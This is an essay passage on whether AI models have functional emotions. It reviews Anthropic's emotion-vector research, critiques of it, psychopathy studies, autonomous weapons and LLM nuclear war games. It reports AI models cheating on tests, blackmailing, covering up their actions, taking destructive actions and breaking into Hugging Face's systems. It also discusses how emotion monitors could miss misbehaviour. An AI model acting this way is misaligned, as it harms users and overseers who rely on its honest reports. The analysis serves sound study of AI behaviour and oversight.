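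Peiris's most interesting case is a mathematical task in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model made honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became active as the model presented its incorrect proof. Peiris regards this satisfaction as an anomaly if the vectors are interpreted as emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people's emotions depend on what they believe they have achieved. For example, most people who wrongly answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem are satisfied with their answer until someone checks the arithmetic.

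Another of her points is harder to answer. In tests of which tasks various Claude models preferred, emotion readings correlated more with an emotion's intensity (0.35 to 0.43) than with its pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked heightened engagement with the task rather than good feeling. This fits poorly with the preference experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in which pleasant emotions seemed to matter most.

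Peiris also objects that the emotional reading is hard to disprove because it needs a different emotion for each kind of bad behaviour. She has a point, though psychologists have independent reasons to distinguish between unpleasant emotions. Williams cites a 2001 experiment by Lerner and Keltner in which frightened people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. Peiris's own theory is also hard to disprove unless somebody specifies the situations in advance, because almost any behaviour fits some description of the situation.

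The two readings are also closer than they appear. Functional desperation can fairly be described as a state in which the options are running out and the model becomes ready to do something extreme. Likewise, a representation of danger that affected a model as fear affects people would be functional fear, even if engineers labelled it "risk level". So Peiris may be right about the vectors without showing that the model lacks states that function like emotions. She mainly casts doubt on whether a list of human emotions captures all the states that matter.

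### Peiris's test

Anthropic has a second tool, the sparse autoencoder, which could help decide between the readings. It finds recurring patterns in a model's activity without starting from a list of emotions, and researchers then work out what each pattern seems to represent. Peiris proposes applying both tools to the same behaviour. In the failed programming tasks, for example, researchers could check whether patterns connected with cheating became active before "desperate" did. If they became active earlier or at the same time, she would take desperation to be a by-product of the situation rather than a cause.

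She would most like to see emotion vector readings from a few episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done, because Anthropic published readings only from other tools. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the other patterns were strongly active, the emotions would not account for something important. The emotional interpretation would still be tenable if the two rose and fell together.

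Peiris thinks Anthropic could easily run the comparison and may already have the results, but nobody appears to have published them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a later paper on AI consciousness that cites her test, treats the steering results as suggestive evidence that the vectors do more than label emotional passages. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes destructive actions and that its internal activity indicates awareness that they are transgressive. But on either reading, a model could register that it is breaking a rule, so this does not settle which reading is right.

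Work on smaller models gives some support to Peiris's idea that the situation comes first. In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) gave three models from Google and Meta nearly 10,000 short texts and asked which emotion each text implied. A model processes text in a series of layers. Patterns for grammar appeared in the earliest layers, patterns for topics, roles and events appeared in later ones, and patterns for emotions appeared later still.

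However, we would expect this order on either theory, since a person also has to register something about the dog before being frightened of it. And the experiment was about recognising an emotion in somebody else's text, which a model might do without being in any such state itself.

### Do other models have them?

Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outsiders can't inspect its internal activity or repeat Anthropic's experiments on it, but they can look for similar structures in models that anyone can download.

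Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional writing. They guided the model to respond with different emotions to texts without any emotion words, so that differences in its activity would come from the emotion and not from the text. They traced each emotion to particular neurons (small processing units) and attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another), and joined these into what they call emotion circuits. According to the paper's summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adjusting these circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, made it express whichever of six basic emotions the researchers chose more than 99 per cent of the time, with no emotional instruction in the prompt.

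This is strong evidence that emotional language depends on identifiable mechanisms inside a model, and that Claude is not the only model that has them. But Wang and colleagues worked only in English, and they controlled only how the model expressed itself. A model could be made to sound furious without changing its choices. Anthropic's blackmail and programming experiments are more relevant to judgement because they measured what the model did.

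Other research weakens the evidence that the vectors represent emotions in any deep sense. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether a much simpler system could pass some of the same checks. It used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near one another. Anthropic's stories were not allowed to name the emotion, but a story about a desperate man might say that he has lost his job, that his wife has left him and that he faces arrest, and such words often occur near "desperate". Averaging the static vectors of a story's words was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics. So a model's success in identifying emotions from stories does not show that it understands emotion beyond such word associations.

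*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) raises a related problem with what activates the vectors. It studied a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. In that model, 51.5 per cent of the emotion vectors' strongest responses were to fragments of text with no real conceptual content, compared with 66.0 per cent for directions chosen at random. The emotion vectors did better than chance, but their true share of irrelevant responses is probably higher than 51.5 per cent, because the count leaves out ambiguous cases such as "pounding", which could describe a heart or a hammer.

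Neither criticism explains the steering results. Adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 made it cheat more, whereas a table of word associations has no behaviour to change. But the criticisms make it risky to assume that a vector represents exactly the emotion it is named after.

### How much of an emotion is it?

The emotion vectors do some of what functional emotions should do. Activation of the "afraid" vector rises with the danger of an overdose, activation of the "desperate" vector falls once the tests pass, and some unpleasant states make Mythos Preview stop and think.

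The emotion vectors are less like moods. Anthropic describes them as mostly local, meaning they track whichever emotion matters to what the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors follow her grief, and may return to tracking Claude's own character when the story ends. A state could still build up over a long task. The model can look back over the whole conversation at each step, so it could work out its desperation afresh from the record of its failures without keeping a mood in between. If someone deleted that record, the desperation would presumably disappear too. By contrast, Elliot's colleagues could have told that he was in a bad mood without knowing what had caused it.

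According to Williams, Sonnet 4.5 distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, but uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. He thinks this counts against treating the vectors as the model's own pleasant or unpleasant states. They might be closer to beliefs about how a character feels, including the character called Claude. But he acknowledges that people also use some of the same brain processes for their own emotions and other people's, so this evidence is not decisive.

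Williams assessed two other studies from 2026 and found similar gaps. Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of past conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. They also gave models a command for ending a conversation, which the models used more often in the kinds of conversation they had rated as unhappy. This link was much stronger in some models than others. The behaviour looks a little like an animal escaping something painful. But a model that had learned that certain topics were inappropriate might end those conversations and call them sad without being in an unpleasant state.

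Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a maze in which one kind of tile earned points and another lost them. They extracted a vector for each outcome. Adding the vector for the bad tile made the model less confident in its answers to unrelated questions, and could make it decide over and over that it had made a mistake. The vectors had the same effects in a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the model must already have had some general measure of whether things were going well. This measure is close to a value function, and Williams is right that it isn't necessarily an emotion, since a chess player can know she is losing without minding much.

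He also lists several effects of emotion that none of these studies looked for. Anxious people and animals pay more attention to threats. People in a bad mood remember unpleasant events more easily and tend to interpret ambiguous things pessimistically. Researchers could test for these effects by steering a model and giving it an ambiguous task.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that Anthropic overlooks the main function of emotion, which is to reorganise how a creature processes information. It argues that a consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means. But the Mythos Preview results are some evidence of reorganisation, because steering changed both what the model did and whether it deliberated first. Even so, stopping to think is only a small part of what fear does to a person. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)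 takes the reasonable middle position that the strongest evidence so far is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

None of this research shows whether a model feels anything, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of the word "emotion" with "memory". A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, and nobody supposes that it experiences remembering. She also gives an example in which Claude's state seems useful. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude had used much of its budget for a task, and Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. If the vector caused this reasoning, it served the kind of function that Simon assigned to emotion. But the example shows only that the two happened together, and in the steering experiments the "desperate"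 vector had harmful effects.

### Watching for desperation

Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor emotion vectors during training and use. A sudden rise in desperation or panic could give early warning that someone should check the model's work. Because desperation can arise in many situations, monitoring this one signal might catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated.

If the vectors are functional emotions that drive behaviour, this plan is sensible, and making a model calmer should sometimes prevent harm. If Peiris is right, the alarm would catch only the dangerous situations people usually describe in emotional terms. A model might break a rule during what looked like routine work without any emotion vector rising. Steering it towards calm might also change its tone but not what it does. For the same reason, she doubts that emotional monitoring would catch a model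 escalating a simulated war.

Even if the emotional interpretation were correct, a monitor that checked only for distress would have missed destructive actions in Mythos Preview, because pleasant states rose before them. Adding an alarm for contentment wouldn't solve this, since it would presumably go off whenever work was going well. Developers would do better to record both the emotion vectors and the patterns found by other tools, then check which of them had changed before past incidents. They could measure how many incidents each signal would have detected and how many false alarms it would have raised without first settling whether it was an emotion.

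Anthropic also advises developers not to train models to hide emotional expression, because such training may leave the underlying states in place and teach the model to mask them, and this masking could spread to other kinds of deception. The post doesn't report any experiment with such training, so the warning is a conjecture. But the steering results make part of it plausible, since Sonnet 4.5 could already cheat while writing calmly when steered toward "desperate", and training it to hide emotion would leave even fewer visible signs.

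The advice also makes sense on Peiris's reading, though for a slightly different reason. If emotional language is a by-product of how the model represents its situation, an outburst is a sign that the model represents itself as cornered. Training away the outbursts would remove that sign without changing the representation. But on either reading, a calm tone is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, so developers who follow the advice will still need to look inside the model.

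Anthropic's third suggestion is to change the data models learn from. Because the vectors seem to come mostly from human writing, it proposes including more examples of people who stay resilient under pressure and show warmth while keeping appropriate boundaries. Later training also affects how active the vectors are. In Sonnet 4.5 it strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", so developers are already shaping these states, whether or not they intend to. The results from Mythos Preview suggest that developers should be careful about which states they encourage, because examples of people who remain calm might need to be balanced by examples of people who worry before they delete something.

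## Does a lack of feeling make a machine more dangerous or more even-handed?

In January 2023, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that AI systems without consciousness will inevitably be sociopaths. In a passage quoted by Futurism, he calls consciousness "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" to make us empathetic and sociable, and says that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". According to his theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same kind of model to understand that other people have minds. A chatbot without such a model might talk pleasantly to people without any sense that they have minds.

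Graziano claims that empathy needs consciousness and that decent behaviour needs empathy. His comparison with sociopaths shows that consciousness isn't enough for empathy, since sociopaths are presumably conscious, but it might still be necessary. The link between empathy and decent behaviour is easier to test, because psychologists have spent decades studying people who have very little empathy.

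### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

"Sociopath" is mostly an everyday word. Researchers usually study psychopathy, which they measure with a checklist that covers callousness, shallow emotions and lack of remorse, but also impulsiveness and a history of crime.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, while hitting the waiter is morally wrong. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that even three-year-olds say talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. Blair's small group of imprisoned psychopaths didn't reliably make this distinction. He thought they saw the rule against hitting as just another rule because other people's pain didn't move them.

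But the psychopaths tended to say that breaking any of the rules was wrong, whoever allowed it. This explanation predicts the opposite mistake, because someone who thinks all rules are mere conventions should say that a teacher could permit anything. Blair suggested that the psychopaths were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy points out that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

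In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 offenders a test designed to remove the incentive to try to look good. They told the offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out those acts. Offenders with high psychopathy scores did as well as the rest, so the researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

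Levy objects that this changed the question, because the offenders now had to predict what most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can do that for a tribe whose morals she doesn't share. He also notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, which makes sense if they were working out how other people use moral words. The total psychopathy score made no difference, but offenders who scored high on its emotional part did worse.

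In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men the dilemmas that Koenigs had used with brain-damaged patients. The psychopaths were emotionally flat by a physical measure as well as on the checklist. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly under stress, while the other groups' did. Yet they answered the dilemmas much as the others did, and were more reluctant to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge than of flipping a switch that would kill a man.

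The experiment supports only part of the title. It measured the men's judgements, and the claim that they don't care comes from their crimes and checklist scores. The finding of no difference is also weak, because 14 people are too few to rule one out. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of the harmful act 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other groups. In a later study, Koenigs found that some psychopaths were unusually willing to approve of such acts.

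In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a small but real link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. The size of the link may depend on what researchers ask. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* finds that psychopathic traits affect what people say they would do but not what they say is acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling for the victim, and that psychopathy affects judgement when the harm is someone's distress.

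So "they know but don't care" is roughly right about psychopaths on most questions, though their lack of feeling also seems to make them worse at understanding what it is like to be frightened or upset.

### Psychopaths and machines

Language models are in a similar position to Levy's anthropologist. They have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people call wrong, and can easily distinguish hitting a waiter from wearing pyjamas. This doesn't show that they accept any moral rule, but a hospital could still use a program that acted on the right rules, whether or not it accepted them.

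Psychopaths are dangerous partly because of what they want. Someone who felt no pity, but also had no desire for money, sex, status or revenge, would have little reason to hurt anybody. A pocket calculator, for example, has no empathy but isn't dangerous. A machine without feelings would also lack greed and spite, though it might have some other goal that led it to do harm.

Empathy may also restrain people less than Graziano supposes. In 2014 David Vachon and colleagues pooled the research on empathy and aggression and found that empathy accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how aggressive people were. Psychopaths' impulsiveness may matter more than their lack of empathy, and a machine need not be impulsive.

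Still, pity may make a person hesitate to hurt someone in a situation that nobody has thought to forbid, and engineers would find that hard to copy with rules. A capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be most dangerous in such situations.

### Empathy and bias

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights only what people point it at. They point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves, and they can't feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.

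Bloom discusses an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Those asked to imagine how Sheri felt were much more likely to move her up. The hospital program would rightly have kept Sheri in her place on the list. But it also left the old woman with the sprained wrist where she was, although she needed somebody to notice her in particular.

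Bloom wants decision-makers to have what he calls rational compassion, which means wanting people to do well and working out how to achieve that without sharing their feelings. This gives some support to the case for a machine that aims at people's welfare, but not for one that is indifferent to it.

Emotions that have nothing to do with a case can also affect its outcome. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win. Unexpected wins had no effect. The judges who gave the longer sentences were mostly graduates of the university, and the extra time went mainly to black defendants.

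A program would give the same sentence whatever happened on Saturday, but that sentence could still be a bad one. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examined how well an algorithm would do a related task, deciding which defendants in New York should wait for trial in jail. Comparing the algorithm with judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

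To get round this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. They began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their later behaviour was on record. They then used the algorithm to select the riskiest of these for jail until the share of defendants released matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the behaviour of those still free with that of the people the stricter judge had released. They estimated that using the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

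These were simulations, and results in real courts have since been less impressive. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, they released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no clear fall in reoffending after judges began to see risk scores at sentencing, partly because judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young offenders. Youth makes people more likely to offend again, but many judges also think it makes them less to blame, and judges would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration even with a better estimate of risk.

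Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and that most of these did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm didn't have, and were less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

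### Soldiers without fear or pity

War is the hardest case for both sides of this debate because it gives people strong reasons to feel fear and anger, and pity is sometimes all that stops them from acting on those feelings.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot first in case the man approaching him has a gun. A robot that has no need to protect itself can wait to find out, even if the delay destroys it. It also would not take revenge, as a soldier might after a friend is killed.

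Arkin pointed to a US Army medical survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He also thought that stress makes people fit what they see to what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing the 290 people on board.

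Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each proposed attack against rules from the laws of war and block any attack that broke them. He thought robots were better off without fear and anger, but in a later version he added something like guilt. If an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted, a number representing guilt would rise, and as it passed each threshold the robot would lose the use of some of its weapons.

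Human Rights Watch took the opposite view in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It describes a mother who sees her two children playing with toy guns near a soldier and runs towards them, shouting. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game and hold his fire, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

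This was a reasonable claim about the robots of 2012, but it concerns recognition, which machines have become much better at since. If a robot could tell a toy gun from a real one and a mother from an attacker, it would not need to feel sorry for her. Arkin's robot would also have some advantage over a terrified soldier, because it could risk taking a second look.

Human Rights Watch argues more persuasively that a dictator who wants to fire on a crowd has to find people willing to do it, and they may refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army shot protesters in Timișoara, but within a week it had changed sides and the regime collapsed. The soldiers may have had several motives, and the deaths at Timișoara show how little anyone can count on pity. But even an unreliable check on a dictator is worth having when there is no other. An army of robots that calmly obeyed every order would remove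 that check, and the governor wouldn't replace it if the dictator could rewrite the rules.

Steadiness is therefore most useful when the orders are good. Arkin's argument concerns soldiers who break sound rules under stress, but the crowd's safety depends on soldiers refusing a bad order. Designers could build robots to refuse certain orders, as developers train language models to refuse certain requests, but that would not protect people from whoever controls the training. Arkin has supported a moratorium on such weapons until someone can show that they behave better than people.

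### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual example of human feeling saving the world. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

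Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut" to *The Washington Post* in 1999, but he also gave reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not picked anything up.

A machine could have made the same inference. Suppose that before the alarm the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 100,000, and that the system would certainly detect a real attack but raised a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The alarm then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which brings them to 1 to 100. Suppose also that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, whereas half of all false alarms would show so few. That multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and they fall to 1 to 5,000. These figures are invented, but anyone who chose similar ones would reach Petrov's conclusion without a gut feeling.

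The satellite system classified the flashes as missiles and had no way to check whether a five-missile attack was plausible. That was a failure of calibration, and it could happen in a machine with feelings as easily as in one without. Petrov's dread of starting a war may have made him look harder for a reason to disbelieve the alarm, but another officer might have been just as frightened and passed the warning on. Since Petrov's feelings and his reasons agreed, we can't tell from the incident which of them led to his decision.

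### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London put language models in charge of both sides of imaginary nuclear crises. He used Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the options for his own analysis, but the models saw only descriptions.

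Peiris writes that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities, in 95 per cent of the crises. In Payne's main results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. Payne reports weapon use separately for each model.

| Share of its games in which the model… | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
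|---|---|---|---|
| made nuclear signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages imply that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical weapons. At least one side could therefore have used them in 20 of the 21 games, also 95 per cent. Not every model used them that often, but even the lower figures are very high.

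The last row is affected by accidents that Payne built in, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. Perhaps the most worrying result is that no model used the eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When models became less aggressive, they just fought less hard.

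### Was dread what they lacked?

In earlier work, Payne argued that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human strategy, "for better and for worse". An inability to dread the results might explain why these models used nuclear weapons, but only models played Payne's games, so there are no human results to compare with theirs. People do seem more cautious in similar exercises. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers playing them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody would really have died. Payne also cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

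The game's design also encouraged aggression. Payne based the two states loosely on the Cold War rivals and gave one of them a leader who took risks and was known for being unpredictable. In some scenarios, he told a rising power that its chance might not come again, or suggested that a country would lose its allies if it backed down. When Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, it was partly playing the character it had been given. A person playing the same part might also have chosen to use missiles.

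GPT-5.2's results are the best evidence against a simple explanation in terms of dread. In games without a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time, and it lost all four of the games it played against the other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won six out of eight. If GPT-5.2 felt no dread, it felt none in either kind of game, so something else must explain the difference. (Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.)

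The deadline may even have increased something like emotion in the model. The "desperate" vector, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail and cheat, also rose when that model was running out of time. A model about to lose a war on the final turn is in a similar position. If GPT-5.2 has a comparable state, it may have attacked out of functional desperation rather than from a lack of functional fear. Peiris suggests that the models may instead have continued the crisis the way such stories usually go, and proposes comparing emotion vectors with other internal patterns while models play these games. Another useful test would be to strengthen fear and reduce desperation, separately, to see whether either change leads a model to make a concession.

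A model can identify a possible mistake in its own reasoning without correcting it. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 wrote in one of its losing games that its awareness of the situation was not leading it to correct its mistakes, and it carried on as before. Elliot also described his problems accurately without changing what he did. Fear might have made Claude stop after expressing its doubt, but so might a rule that made it reconsider whenever it expressed one.

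### When models would rather do nothing

Language models' choices in other moral decisions suggest that a lack of feeling does not make them ruthless. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, the models usually preferred to do nothing, and their bias towards inaction was stronger than people's.

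Most of the models also tended to answer "no". A model might say no both when asked whether someone should report a friend and when asked whether she should keep quiet, so its advice depended on how the question was worded. People did not show this bias. Cheung and colleagues found the same biases with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases mainly to that training.

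Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and some psychopaths may approve of sacrificing one person to save several because they don't feel the horror that stops other people. Chatbots presumably don't feel it either, but they tend to approve less often than people do. Training can evidently shift a machine's judgements in either direction without making it feel anything, so developers could probably choose how willing a model is to approve.

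These results also count against the idea that a machine without feelings must be impartial. A judge whose team has lost is harsher for a week, and different judges support different teams. A model's bias towards "no" affects everybody who asks it a question phrased in the same way, and doesn't wear off. But the model's bias is easier to find and correct, because researchers can put the same question to it in two forms a thousand times, which they can't do with a judge.

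Users may not notice the bias. In another 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This shows that the model can explain a moral view well, but someone who reads a single well-argued answer can't see that the model would have argued for the opposite if asked the reverse question.

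### The power to question ends

The philosopher Sasha Mudd thinks machines lack a certain kind of reason rather than feeling. In an essay for *Aeon*, quoted in Science and Culture Today, she recalls hearing a computer scientist define intelligence as getting better at optimisation through experience. She recognised this as the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume thought people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want.

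Mudd sides with Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason also includes "the power to ask whether an end is worthy of us". A person can ask whether she could want everyone to act as she plans to, and whether her plan treats other people as persons or as mere tools. Mudd's example of what happens without this power is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills. They were very good at finding ways to pursue their end, which was a score. The evaluation organisation METR reported that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

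On this view, Graziano is worried about the wrong thing. Kant described a man whose own troubles have destroyed all his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because he sees that he ought to. Kant thought this help had more moral worth than it would if the man enjoyed giving it. He also held that the moral law applies to every rational being, not just to humans. A machine that felt nothing could therefore meet his standard in principle, and warm feelings might not be enough to meet it.

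Mudd's distinction between people and machines is less convincing. She says that a merely mechanical being is driven by its earlier states, whereas a rational being can imagine something that doesn't yet exist, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law, and act to bring it about. But a chess program also represents positions that don't exist yet and tries to reach them, although it can't ask whether winning is worthwhile. People's brains have earlier states too, and this doesn't stop them from deciding things, as Turing pointed out about the laws of nature.

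It may be impossible to use Kant's tests without some feeling for other people. To avoid treating someone as a tool, one has to know what she cares about and what would harm her. Levy argues that psychopaths are bad at imagining the past and future, and therefore don't fully understand what a person is or why persons matter. If he is right, they may be able to recite Kant's principle and still misapply it. But he describes a failure of understanding, and a machine might be good at imagining how a person's life would go while feeling nothing about it.

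In a column for *Prospect*, Mudd worries less about rogue machines than about people who come to value intelligence only for its results and stop learning to think for themselves. Such people would struggle to notice when a machine was pursuing the wrong goal. The hospital staff could have asked whether the queue should be based on predicted deaths, but they had good reason to stop asking once the program's predictions were better than theirs.

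Current models can produce a competent Kantian criticism of almost any aim. As with Claude's remark about risk, it is unclear whether the criticism changes what they do next. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task whose stated measure of success conflicts with its obvious purpose, such as a queue that ranks patients only by their chance of dying that night. They would record whether the model questions the measure without prompting, and whether it stops using the measure until somebody answers. Varying the wording and setting between trials would help distinguish a model that examines its aims from one that has learned when people expect an objection.

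## Can people predict and trust a machine that does not share their feelings?

Most people who depend on a machine can't run experiments on it. A nurse who works with the hospital program has to guess what it will do from the little she has seen of it. She often guesses what her colleagues will do by asking herself how she would feel in their position. That method may mislead her if the program feels nothing, which is the main reason to think people can't predict a machine without emotions.

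### Putting oneself in the machine's place

Philosophers call this method mental simulation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed its modern theory in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what she would do, and expects the opponent to do the same. She doesn't need a theory of how minds work because she uses her own mind as a model. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave by testing a model instead of calculating from the laws of aerodynamics.

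The simulation goes wrong if she includes her own preferences in it. Leaving them out takes effort, so the theory predicts that people will often expect others to think as they do. A voter who thinks one candidate is obviously better may be astonished when a friend votes for another.

Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a kind of theorizing. If he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about physics, and he didn't see why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people are similar enough for one person's mind to go through much the same steps as another's, which isn't possible with a bridge.

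This is a good defence of simulation between people, but it implies that simulation will be unreliable for a machine unlike us. A nurse who imagined herself in the hospital program's place, faced with an old woman who had bruises up her arm, would feel uneasy and expect the program to do something, but the program had no such reaction.

Heal also thought that simulation works only where one thought follows sensibly from another. If a friend wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it, anyone can work out that he will ring the restaurant. But if he has taken an unfamiliar drug, people can't work out what state he will be in by imagining his situation. They have to know what the drug does. So people may be able to follow a machine's reasoning about a delivery or a chess position whether or not it has feelings. The quirks a machine picks up in training are more like the effects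 of the drug. Imagining being a chatbot couldn't reveal that it tends to answer "no" to moral questions however they are worded.

Language models learned from human writing and behave like people in some ways. Someone who imagined facing an impossible programming task with time running out might well have predicted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat. But the resemblance is inconsistent, and people can't rely on a model's tone to judge when it holds, because a state that works like desperation may leave no visible sign.

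### Predicting from goals

Dennett (1971) described a method of prediction that doesn't require the predictor to resemble the thing predicted. In *Intentional Systems*, he considered how someone playing against a chess computer could anticipate its moves. She could work from the physical state of its components and the laws of nature (the physical stance), or follow its program on the assumption that it works as designed (the design stance). Neither is practical against a good program, because even in 1971 the best ones were too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance. Her best hope is to assume that the computer has certain information and goals, work out the most rational move, and expect that one. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

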